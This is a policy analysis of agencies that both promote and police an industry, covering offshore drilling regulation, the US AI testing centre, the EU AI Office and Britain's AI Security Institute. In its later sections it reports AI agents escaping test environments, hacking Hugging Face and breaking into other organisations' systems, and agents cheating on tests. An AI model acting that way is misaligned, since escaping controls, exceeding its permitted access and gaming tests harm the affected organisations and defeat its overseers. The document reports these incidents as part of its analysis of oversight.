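The average gap compares mixed agencies with other agencies that do different work. A government deciding whether to split an agency needs to compare it with the two bodies that would replace it. Suppose a mixed agency scores 48 and unmixed agencies average 57. If its two successors would each score 45 because they could no longer share staff and information, splitting it would be a mistake.

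Carrigan argues that two goals may conflict even when the tasks that serve them support each other. For instance, the government wants high lease revenue and safe wells, and it needs to understand the geology of the seabed for both. Splitting the goals between two offices would mean either hiring two sets of geologists or making one office wait for the other's reports. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, call the coordination challenge "inevitable" when Congress gives several agencies power over one field.

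Carrigan also built a formal model of the choice. A politician wants to prevent a large oil spill and to collect a certain amount of revenue. Achieving both is worth 1 + d, only preventing a spill is worth v, and only collecting the revenue is worth 1 − v. In any period, conditions for each job are equally likely to be good or hopeless. A job's chance of success equals its share of the budget if conditions are good and is zero if they are hopeless.

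A combined agency sees the conditions for both jobs before it divides the budget, while a politician funding separate agencies has to divide it in advance. Suppose d is 1, v is one half, and conditions for the two jobs are unrelated. The politician gives each separate agency half the budget, and the expected value is 0.3125. A combined agency divides its budget evenly when conditions are good for both jobs and spends everything on one job when only that job can succeed. Its expected value is 0.4375, 40% higher.

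The drawback of a combined agency is that it may not know what the politician wants. If m is the agency's estimate of v, and k is the correlation between conditions for the two jobs, joining them is better when

2d(1 − k²) + (1 + k)²(4v − 2m − 1)(2m − 1) > 4(2v − 1)²

This version of the condition applies if the politician would fund both separate agencies. The first term reflects the value of being able to move money, and the second reflects how well the agency understands the politician. The right-hand side grows when the politician cares much more about one job, because it is then easier to set a sensible budget in advance.

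For example, let d be 2 and v be 0.9, so that the politician cares far more about spills than revenue, and let conditions again be unrelated. Two separate agencies produce an expected value of 0.455. A combined agency that understands the politician's priorities does better, producing 0.52. If it instead believes that the politician cares far more about revenue, with m at 0.1, it produces 0.44, slightly less than the separate agencies.

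The model shows that joining two conflicting goals can make sense, but its assumptions favour joining them. To isolate the effects of information, Carrigan assumed that the agency always tries to do what the politician wants. This leaves out the incentive to favour measurable work that Holmstrom and Milgrom described. The model also measures performance by the politician's wishes, so an agency that neglects safety counts as performing well if the politician cares too little about it.

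The model also does not always support Carrigan's conclusion that flexibility is worth most when conditions for the two jobs are unrelated. If the politician values the jobs equally, the gain from joining them is (1 − k)/8, which is largest when whatever helps one job hurts the other. Carrigan gives the example of a rise in the price of oil, which makes revenue easier to collect and spills harder to prevent.

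In the model, a combined agency would respond to that change by moving its whole budget to revenue, because it could do nothing about spills. A real drilling boom makes safety work harder but also more necessary. MMS added hardly any inspectors during the deepwater boom, which is close to the efficient response in the model.

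## Does the US government's AI testing centre promote AI, police it, or both?

The centre has a dual mandate on paper, since its official tasks include testing AI models for dangers and defending American AI companies against foreign regulation. But it cannot police companies, because it has no power to make them submit a model, fix a fault or delay a release. In 2026 it also lost two directors and, on instructions from Trump administration officials, stopped publishing at least some of its results. The evidence that its promotional duties caused these problems is weak. National security concerns, rivalry between officials and hostility to one company explain more of them.

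### From safety institute to "super intelligence"

The Biden administration founded the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In May 2024 the institute set three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to spread good safety practices, and to support the people and institutions working on safety. It belonged to the Commerce Department, which exists to help the economy grow, but none of the three goals depended on how well American companies competed with foreign ones.

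On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. The title of the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". It also gained promotional duties. According to NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, the centre was now to be the industry's primary point of contact in the government, resist foreign regulation and help the United States dominate international standards.

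The second renaming, to CAISSI in autumn 2026, changed much less. The task list is nearly the same as in 2025, except that "SI", for super intelligence, replaces "AI". The dual mandate therefore dates from June 2025, and the troubles of 2026 began well before the centre took its latest name.

### Sorting the tasks

The table paraphrases NIST's published list of tasks for CAISI. Some tasks are hard to classify because the same work can both protect the public and help American companies.

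| Task | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Be the industry's main contact for testing and joint research | Mostly promotion | Companies become customers, though testers also gain access to models |
| Write security guidelines and help companies develop voluntary standards | Mostly oversight | The advice aims at safer products, but companies may ignore it |
| Sign voluntary agreements with developers and test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Oversight | This is the core of the safety work |
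| Compare American and foreign systems and follow the international competition | Mostly promotion | The results show who is ahead |
| Look for backdoors, security holes and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Oversight of foreign companies | The work protects users and also helps American competitors |
| Develop and run tests with other departments | Either | It depends on the test |
| Oppose burdensome foreign rules and secure US dominance of standards | Promotion | Officials fail if American companies lose |

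The list does not assign the two kinds of work to separate offices, so on paper CAISI separates them even less than the Marine Minerals Administration, which has one deputy director for leasing and another for safety.

The first and last tasks could each conflict with testing. As the industry's contact point, the centre needs companies to keep coming back, which gives it a reason not to embarrass them. Its work abroad could also give it a reason to withhold findings. If its testers found that an American model gave real help to someone trying to make a chemical weapon, publishing the result would warn the public, but it would also give European regulators an argument for the kind of rules the centre is supposed to resist. There is no known case of this happening.

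The tasks can also support each other. Testing models and writing technical standards both need people who know how to measure what a model can do, much as leasing and rig safety both need geologists. The United States would have a better claim to set the world's standards if its tests were the best available, but foreign governments would have to trust those tests. They might not if they thought the centre was too lenient with its customers.

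The list also directs the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. It does not mention AI systems escaping their makers' control, although that became a public worry during 2026. But the three named risks are only examples, so the centre can still study this one, and its research blog has covered AI agents that cheat on tests.

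### The power to stop a model lies elsewhere

*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to the centre. The article is the most detailed account of the centre's influence in Washington.

In June, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that the company responded by disabling both models for all customers. The decision formally came from the Commerce Department, so the department responsible for economic growth had taken a leading American product off the market. This counts against the idea that an agency that promotes an industry will never restrain it.

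It is weaker evidence that the department did so because of safety tests. According to Transformer, the outcome depended on a contest among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks. The centre seems to have tested the model a few days before Anthropic withdrew it, and Chris Fall, then the centre's director, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials afterwards, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access. Transformer also describes the centre as peripheral when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

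Some of this account comes from unnamed sources, and the officials involved had reasons to exaggerate their own importance. But CAISI clearly lacks the power to refuse a permit, which MMS had and did not use against BP. A tougher centre with the same powers as CAISI could only have briefed the same officials more forcefully.

The companies' documents suggest that the centre had little visible effect on the models either. OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that Britain's much larger institute found, but none that CAISI found. The American testers may have reported their findings privately.

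### Little money and no permanent director

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal 2026. Transformer puts the centre's budget at about $15 million, because it also received a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. This explains why the budget of the centre's British counterpart is about eight times as large according to ABC News, but almost six times as large according to Transformer.

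Unlike MMS, the centre collects no revenue from the industry and has no leases to sell, so it does not face the financial temptation that critics saw there. It depends instead on companies for access to their unreleased models, and on Congress and the White House for money.

The centre does have technical expertise, which MMS mostly lacked. Transformer reports that people in Washington regard its technical staff as among the best in the government. They include Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as their developers intend (alignment). But the centre is so small that losing a few people would weaken that expertise, and ABC News reports that some staff have left.

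In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he took the job, reportedly in part because the administration disliked Anthropic. The Pentagon had already designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its technology for "any lawful purpose". A safety regulator might have had good reason to hesitate over the appointment because of a different concern, a possible conflict of interest, since Burns would have overseen tests of his former employer's models.

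Fall resigned in July, three months after taking over, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became the centre's acting head, according to Bennet (2026) in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. In early November the centre still had no permanent leader.

Raman's two posts bring the conflict between promoting AI and policing it closer to the testers. In August NIST joined the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up AI innovation. It gave the work to its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure, not to the testing centre (NIST, 2026). Raman nevertheless ran both NIST and the testing centre, which looks for dangers in AI models. MMS directors spent most of their time on revenue, but there is no comparable account of Raman's time.

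### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gave other agencies a large part in testing. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) is titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which includes both parts of the dual mandate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order directs agencies to protect federal systems against attacks that use AI and to work with companies on AI security.

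Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, described the new testing arrangements in a letter to two White House officials, published by the Office of Senator Budd (2026). They work in three steps:

1. The Treasury secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) create a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can carry out or assist cyberattacks.
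2. The same agencies decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The NSA director decides when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers.

The order also called for a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A shorter window is easier for companies to accept but leaves less time to find and fix problems.

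This arrangement could improve on CAISI's. The NSA and CISA are security agencies, and their main job is not to help AI companies win customers. Giving them the cyber tests would structurally separate part of the safety work from the industry's official contact point. The Treasury's role weakens that separation, because the department also has an interest in growth.

The improvement has drawbacks. Biological and chemical tests need other specialists, and some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. Classification also keeps the results from outside researchers. CAISI's job was to lead unclassified evaluations, which a government can publish most easily.

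### The halt to public reports

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo's summary of that article names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials. The pause was to last while the government implemented the order, and the centre would continue testing models internally.

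Officials were worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a serious reason to withhold some details, since a report that describes which attacks a model can carry out might help an attacker choose a tool. But it is a better reason to edit reports than to stop them, because a government can announce that a model failed a test without explaining how to repeat the failure.

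In a letter, Budd asked the administration to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He praised its reports for comparing Chinese models with American ones and for exposing security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. He thought open findings would help American researchers and companies compete. The centre's promotional role was therefore a reason to bring the reports back, even for a senator who cared little about AI safety.

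### Did only reports on American models stop?

The centre has kept publishing some research, although ABC News wrote in November that it had stopped. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page public report on a Chinese model, is dated 8 July, about a month after the reported pause. The centre also still publishes on methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened its draft guidance for comment on 24 November.

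No public report on an American model appears to have come out since the pause. This is consistent with an order covering only American models, but does not prove there was one. The administration has not published its instructions, so it might have approved the GLM-5.2 report as a single exception or allowed reports case by case.

The difference could also have an innocent explanation. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. The centre needed no agreement with its maker, Z.ai, and revealed only what a determined user could discover. American companies often give testers access to models before release and expect confidentiality. Even a centre with no promotional duty would therefore find it easier to publish on the Chinese model than on American ones.

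The centre published more about American models at first. In late 2024 it released reports with its British counterpart on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The two evaluations that Budd's letter cites, from September 2025 and May 2026, are both about DeepSeek. If the centre's published work had already shifted towards Chinese models before the June pause, the pause would have continued an existing trend.

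An agency interested only in promoting American companies would have had little reason to publish most of the findings in the GLM-5.2 report. The testers judged the Chinese model to be probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released on 16 June. They found its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released the previous December, and its cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. That put it only about six months behind the American models overall and four months behind in cyber. They called its safeguards and security "mixed".

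Honest reports can mislead if they cover only one country's models. A buyer who reads about the flaws of Chinese models and nothing about American ones may conclude that the American ones have fewer flaws. The centre's tests may support that conclusion, but nobody outside the centre can check.

NIST has set up another way to grade models, the AI Technology Evaluation. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported in July that it would use exclusive data to measure performance in selected areas. Measuring performance does not show how much harm a model could do, so the platform does not replace the missing reports.

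### An unpublished framework

CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not release it. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures that month. Lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc", while the companies offered ideas that would allow their federal contracts to continue.

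By early September, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued federal agencies for more information about how they test AI models. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported the group's complaint that the agencies had revealed very little about this testing. The two sides reached an agreement later that month. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, Cairncross's office then declined to produce key documents anyway.

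Governments have good reason to keep some test questions secret, because a company that knew them could train its model to pass, but this does not justify keeping the basic rules secret. Without seeing the framework, the public cannot know which models it covers, which agency tests them, or what officials do when a model performs badly. Transformer reported in July that the centre was expected to play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards, but outsiders cannot tell whether it was given that role.

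In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, the Accord on Super Intelligence. Six developers joined. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the White House then created the Super Intelligence Force to carry out the accord. Under the plan, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own organisation for safety and security standards.

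Such an organisation would know the technology better than almost any government office. MMS took a similar risk when it left well cementing to an industry committee, but it could at least write a binding rule if the committee's work proved inadequate. ABC News reports that the administration has not explained how it will check whether the AI companies keep their promises.

### Reporting to the White House

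Two former government officials told the Associated Press, for the November article on ABC News, that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the article does not name the office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that political appointees could change or tone down findings to please technology companies. Even before this arrangement, the centre had little formal protection against that. It has no fixed terms for directors, no funding protected from executive influence and no statute of its own. The White House had already removed one director, and other officials had stopped the centre's reports, although the article calls it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department.

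The arrangement also leaves promotion and oversight in the same centre, although it moves decisions higher in the government. It changes who can put pressure on the centre, and informal reporting makes that pressure harder to trace than an order from the commerce secretary would be.

Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June support the claim about prominence. If people with access to the president decide what happens to a dangerous model, a centre without that access will test the model but learn of the decision only after it is made. In Britain, an official of the AI institute also advises the prime minister. In Walter Cruickshank's account of the offshore split, a safety official similarly gained influence by attending the regular meetings with political leaders.

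Access to the White House is most useful when the official can also disagree in public. A centre that reports to the White House but publishes little has to rely on persuasion. Publishing its results could embarrass an administration that ignored them.

Cairncross, whose office refused the documents, has since left his post as White House cyber director. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the change on 20 November in *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*. There is no sign yet that his departure has brought back the missing reports.

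### Which harms are documented?

Critics of the centre's position describe several harms, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Harm | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The public learns less about dangers in American models | Documented, although the exact limits on publication are unknown |
| The White House interferes in the choice of director | Documented; the motive comes from press reports |
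| Officials make major decisions with little regard to test results | Reported by Transformer, partly from unnamed sources |
| Officials alter findings to please companies | Feared, with no known case |
| Staff test American models less rigorously because they also promote them | Feared, with no evidence either way |
| Officials use testing to favour or punish particular companies | Feared; the dismissal of Burns makes it more plausible |

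None of the documented harms clearly comes from the dual mandate. The White House could have removed the director, and officials could have stopped the reports, even if the centre had no promotional duties. Those duties may have won it allies, such as Budd. OpenAI also called on policymakers to give the centre more money and support, perhaps because it wants a capable tester or because it prefers a friendly federal office to stricter state laws.

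The usual argument about dual mandates is that an agency that promotes an industry would be expected to favour the whole industry. Favouritism between companies is a different risk. The administration was hostile to one company, and political appointees who control a tester could use it against that company as easily as they could tell it to go easy on another. Removing the centre's promotional duties would not reduce this risk.

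Of the concerns about the centre, the fear that it tests models too leniently most resembles MMS's record on offshore drilling and is the hardest to investigate. Outsiders could eventually compare MMS's permits with the rules, but to judge CAISI's tests they would need to know which models the staff examined, how long they had, and what they found. The pause on reports therefore also did harm by withholding evidence that could have cleared the centre.

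### Bills to put the centre into law

The centre exists by decision of commerce secretaries, much as MMS existed by decision of interior secretaries. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to give the centre a basis in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032.

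Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called that sum "insufficient" for the centre's many responsibilities. He proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew the right figure. Transformer also attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that prevented the committee from exceeding $20 million. Obernolte withdrew another proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

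A law would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit people who want a stable job. It would not necessarily make the centre independent, as the case of the Special Trustee for American Indians showed. A law that copied the current task list would also make the promotional duties permanent, whereas a new secretary could now drop them with an announcement.

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million for the centre and have it license private auditors of AI models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The centre could presumably withhold a licence from a careless auditor, which would give it a little of the power it lacks, but it still could not stop a model. The draft would also override many state AI laws. Most Democrats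 found that provision too sweeping, and Transformer wrote in July that it had left the draft with almost no chance in the current Congress.

Interest in the subject did not quickly lead to legislation. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, found lawmakers occupied with other things in early September, even as new reports of rogue AI agents appeared. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January will expire, as all six offshore bills did in January 2011.

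After the November elections, Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, urged the next Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026). On 7 December ITI, a trade association for technology companies, proposed a single federal approach to the safety of the most advanced models (ITI, 2026). The offshore oil and gas industry's trade associations, by contrast, mostly argued against detailed federal rules until a disaster made some unavoidable. AI companies may be asking for rules earlier because they expect them anyway and would rather have one federal set than fifty state ones.

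## How do Europe, Britain and Asian governments combine the two jobs for AI?

The EU AI Office both regulates the makers of advanced AI and promotes AI in Europe. It can demand documents from a company, test its models and prepare a fine, which gives it much stronger powers than the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Britain's AI Security Institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. South Korea and India each give both jobs to a single ministry, and Japan has a law that promotes AI but contains no penalties. The two jobs clashed most clearly in India, where the technology ministry told companies to get permission before releasing untested AI models, then dropped the demand two weeks later.

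### The EU AI Office's two sets of duties

The European Commission, the EU's executive, founded the European AI Office while the AI Act was still a draft. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) gives the office two sets of tasks. Under the AI Act, it develops tests for general-purpose models, watches for unforeseen risks, investigates possible breaches and helps the Commission prepare its decisions. It must also "support the accelerated development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI systems" that add to the EU's competitiveness and growth.

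This is a dual mandate, because the officials would fail at part of their job if AI did not spread in Europe. The office only has to promote "trustworthy" AI, which reduces the conflict. But the officials' colleagues decide what counts as trustworthy while also trying to speed up adoption.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of task. Since 2 August 2025 the AI Act has required companies that sell such models in the EU to document how the models work, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Companies whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, reduce those dangers, secure the models and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

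The Commission alone enforces these rules, but it shares enforcement of the rest of the act with the member states. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls this shared enforcement a hybrid model.

The act also adds to the office's promotional work. The office must give small companies templates and information to help them comply, and the Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Act* (2024) lists promoting public understanding of AI's benefits and risks among the office's tasks. Neither task is likely to weaken enforcement. Small companies that understand the rules are easier to regulate, whereas a duty to raise Europe's competitiveness could discourage tough decisions.

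### One office inside the Commission

The European AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, the European Commission's department for digital policy. It has more than 125 staff in six units, according to the Commission's web page *European AI Office*. Two units do most of the safety work. According to TechRepublic's *What is the EU's AI Office?*, the regulation and compliance unit investigates companies and handles penalties, while the AI safety unit develops ways to find and reduce systemic risks. The other four deal with research and robotics, innovation policy, AI for social purposes, and AI in health.

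Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the two safety-related units had 71 people between them in August 2026. So more than half of the office appears to work on oversight.

The AI Office has the weakest form of structural separation, with one set of units for promotion and another for safety oversight under the same head. The director-general of DG CONNECT is also responsible for both jobs, as is Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner who oversees the department and whose title is Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty. The office prepares the case for a fine but cannot impose one. The Commission, which also wants Europe's AI industry to grow, makes that decision.

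The two jobs also share funding. Under the founding decision, the office's operating costs come from the AI budget of the Digital Europe Programme, which the decision lists among the EU's measures for encouraging the use of AI. Testing a dangerous model could therefore compete for funding with helping companies adopt AI.

EU law requires national governments to give their regulators more independence than the Commission has given its own AI Office. The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". The EU's 2013 offshore drilling directive made most national governments separate safety regulation from licensing, but the AI Act contains no similar rule for the AI Office.

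The arrangement has two safeguards, but neither protects the office from the Commission's own economic goals. The EU treaties make the Commission independent of national governments, so a minister in Paris or Berlin cannot order the office to drop a case. A scientific panel of independent experts can also formally alert the office to a systemic risk. The office does not have to act on an alert, but ignoring one would be embarrassing if the danger turned out to be real.

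Critics have also complained about the companies' influence on the code of practice, which explains how developers can comply with the act. The office's founding decision gives it the task of encouraging such codes and setting up forums with AI companies. During the drafting, model developers had dedicated workshops with the experts who led it. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, argued in 2025 that this gave the companies privileged access. A regulator with no promotional duty would still have needed to consult the companies, because they know their models best.

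### What the office can do to a company

WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, reports that the European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after companies' duties began. A case under the AI Act can go through four stages.

1. **Information.** The Commission asks the company for documents or answers.
2. **Evaluation.** If the answers are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
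3. **Corrective measures.** The Commission can ask the company to comply with the act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **A fine.** The maximum is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, a far more serious threat than the daily fines BSEE could impose on oil companies in 2011.

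In the second stage, testers also do not have to keep a company happy to get access to its model, a problem that Britain and the United States have not solved. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing to let it test the model. The testers still need the company's engineers to explain how the model works, which can create some of the same dependence.

### The first cases

The office began using its powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies before the office, described the office's approach until then as "very cooperative". Companies whose models pose a systemic risk received extra questions. The Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web reported in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas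 del AI Act* (2026) that the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered both safety and copyright.

The requests followed a summer in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

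In October Virkkunen disclosed that the office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, describes two incidents behind the questions. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had entered the systems of three organisations without permission. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient and pressed further, which the American testing centre could not have done.

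It is unclear whether the act covers what happened. Euronews asked in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) whether the rules apply to models that escape during testing, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the act reaches. The companies can point to a clause that exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission can answer that the act also requires companies to reduce systemic risks arising from a model's development, and that some of the models may already have been on sale. If the companies are right, the gap is in the law, and an office with no duty to promote AI would face it too.

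The office does not appear to have issued a fine or ordered a model withdrawn yet. But the powers were only four months old in early December, so the lack of penalties is weak evidence of how willing the office is to use them.

These cases are also a poor test of the dual mandate because the office has to promote the EU's competitiveness, and OpenAI and Anthropic are American. That duty gives it little reason to protect them and might even give it a reason to be harsh. A better test would be a serious case against Mistral, the French company that makes Europe's best-known general-purpose models, but none is on record. If the office treated Mistral more gently than OpenAI for a similar fault, the promotional duty would be an obvious possible explanation.

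### The delay to the AI Act

The closest thing to a documented clash between the two jobs in the EU is the "AI omnibus", a set of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 to make the AI Act simpler and friendlier to innovation. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the proposal would delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. EU lawmakers reached a political agreement on the amendments on 7 May 2026.

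The AI Office's web page lists the omnibus, which delays part of the AI Act, among initiatives that promote the development and adoption of AI. The office, which helps enforce the act, is thus presenting the delay as a service to industry, the kind of choice critics of dual mandates expect.

However, the case is weaker than it looks. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, so a regulator responsible only for safety might also have preferred to wait. The Commission made its choice in public and needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. The powers over general-purpose models, which include the most advanced AI, started on time.

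Under the amendments, the AI Office will also supervise AI products made by the same company as the model inside them, according to *EU AI Office Gains Supervisory Power Over General-Purpose AI*, a summary of the deal by the Irish consultancy FoxxeLabs. National authorities will still supervise some areas, including law enforcement and finance. An agency trying to avoid conflict with the industry would probably not have sought this extra responsibility.

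### Too few people for the work

Critics of the office have worried more about its size than about its promotional duties. In 2025 Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half of the £100 million Britain initially gave its institute. At least two of the office's staff left for the British institute that year. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

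The two units have 71 people for some 30 companies, or more than two officials for each company. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts during 2027, which would bring them to around 110. MMS inspectors had a heavier workload, but they could work through a checklist. Because nobody has a reliable one for finding out whether a new AI model will deceive its testers, a few excellent researchers may matter more than the total number of staff.

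The shortage could make the promotional duty more harmful. If the office has too few specialists, its head must choose between putting one on a difficult investigation or on a programme that will produce visible results this year. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that the head will tend to favour the work that is easier to measure. The separate units give some protection, as long as the head does not move people between them.

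### Britain's institute changes departments

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has no duty to promote AI companies, but it has always been part of a department that has one. Until July 2026 this was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT also ran the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme launched in January 2025 to build data centres and spread AI through the economy.

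DSIT championed the technology industry and also housed the testers of its most dangerous products, an arrangement the industry liked. When Andy Burnham was about to become prime minister and was considering abolishing DSIT, two industry groups, techUK and the Startup Coalition, asked him to keep it. Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* quotes their praise for a department that "champions the sector in the Cabinet".

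Burnham broke up DSIT anyway. In the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, published on 22 July 2026, he moved UK AISI, which tests AI, to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office also took on the work of promoting AI, including AI strategy, getting the public sector to use AI, and a new AI Taskforce, which is to "unlock the opportunities it holds for growth, prosperity and public sector transformation".

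The new department may also acquire a financial interest in AI companies. Raconteur reports that the Cabinet Office shares control of the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British firms such as Isomorphic Labs. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns both Isomorphic and Google DeepMind, a leading developer of the kind of models UK AISI tests. The government could therefore profit from one Alphabet company while its testers look for faults in another's models. The link is indirect, and there is no evidence that it has affected a test.

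One minister also covers both jobs. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, addresses Kanishka Narayan as AI minister in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. Narayan attends cabinet but ranks below the secretaries of state. UK AISI therefore belongs on the second rung, where two bodies sit under one official who is not the head of the department. The prime minister chairs a new cabinet committee on AI that is also responsible for both growth and safety.

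The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that the reorganisation would create uncertainty and a loss of focus just as DSIT had recovered from being set up. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained on 7 September that it had asked in July to meet UK AISI and had waited almost two months for confirmation. The reorganisation may explain the delay.

UK AISI is now much closer to the prime minister, who can use its findings immediately. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it stressed how uncertain this was. Burnham read from the letter in Parliament the next day (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). UK AISI also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI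 could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham had the warning published even though it didn't help his government persuade people to adopt AI. But that was his decision, and a prime minister less worried about AI could have kept the letter private.

### The new name and the published tests

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime. He also said that its staff had always had these priorities and that their work did not centre on bias or freedom of speech (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

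On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's AI in public services. This made Britain a potential customer of a company whose models UK AISI tested. UK AISI was given no new promotional tasks when it was renamed, but the American centre was when it was renamed four months later.

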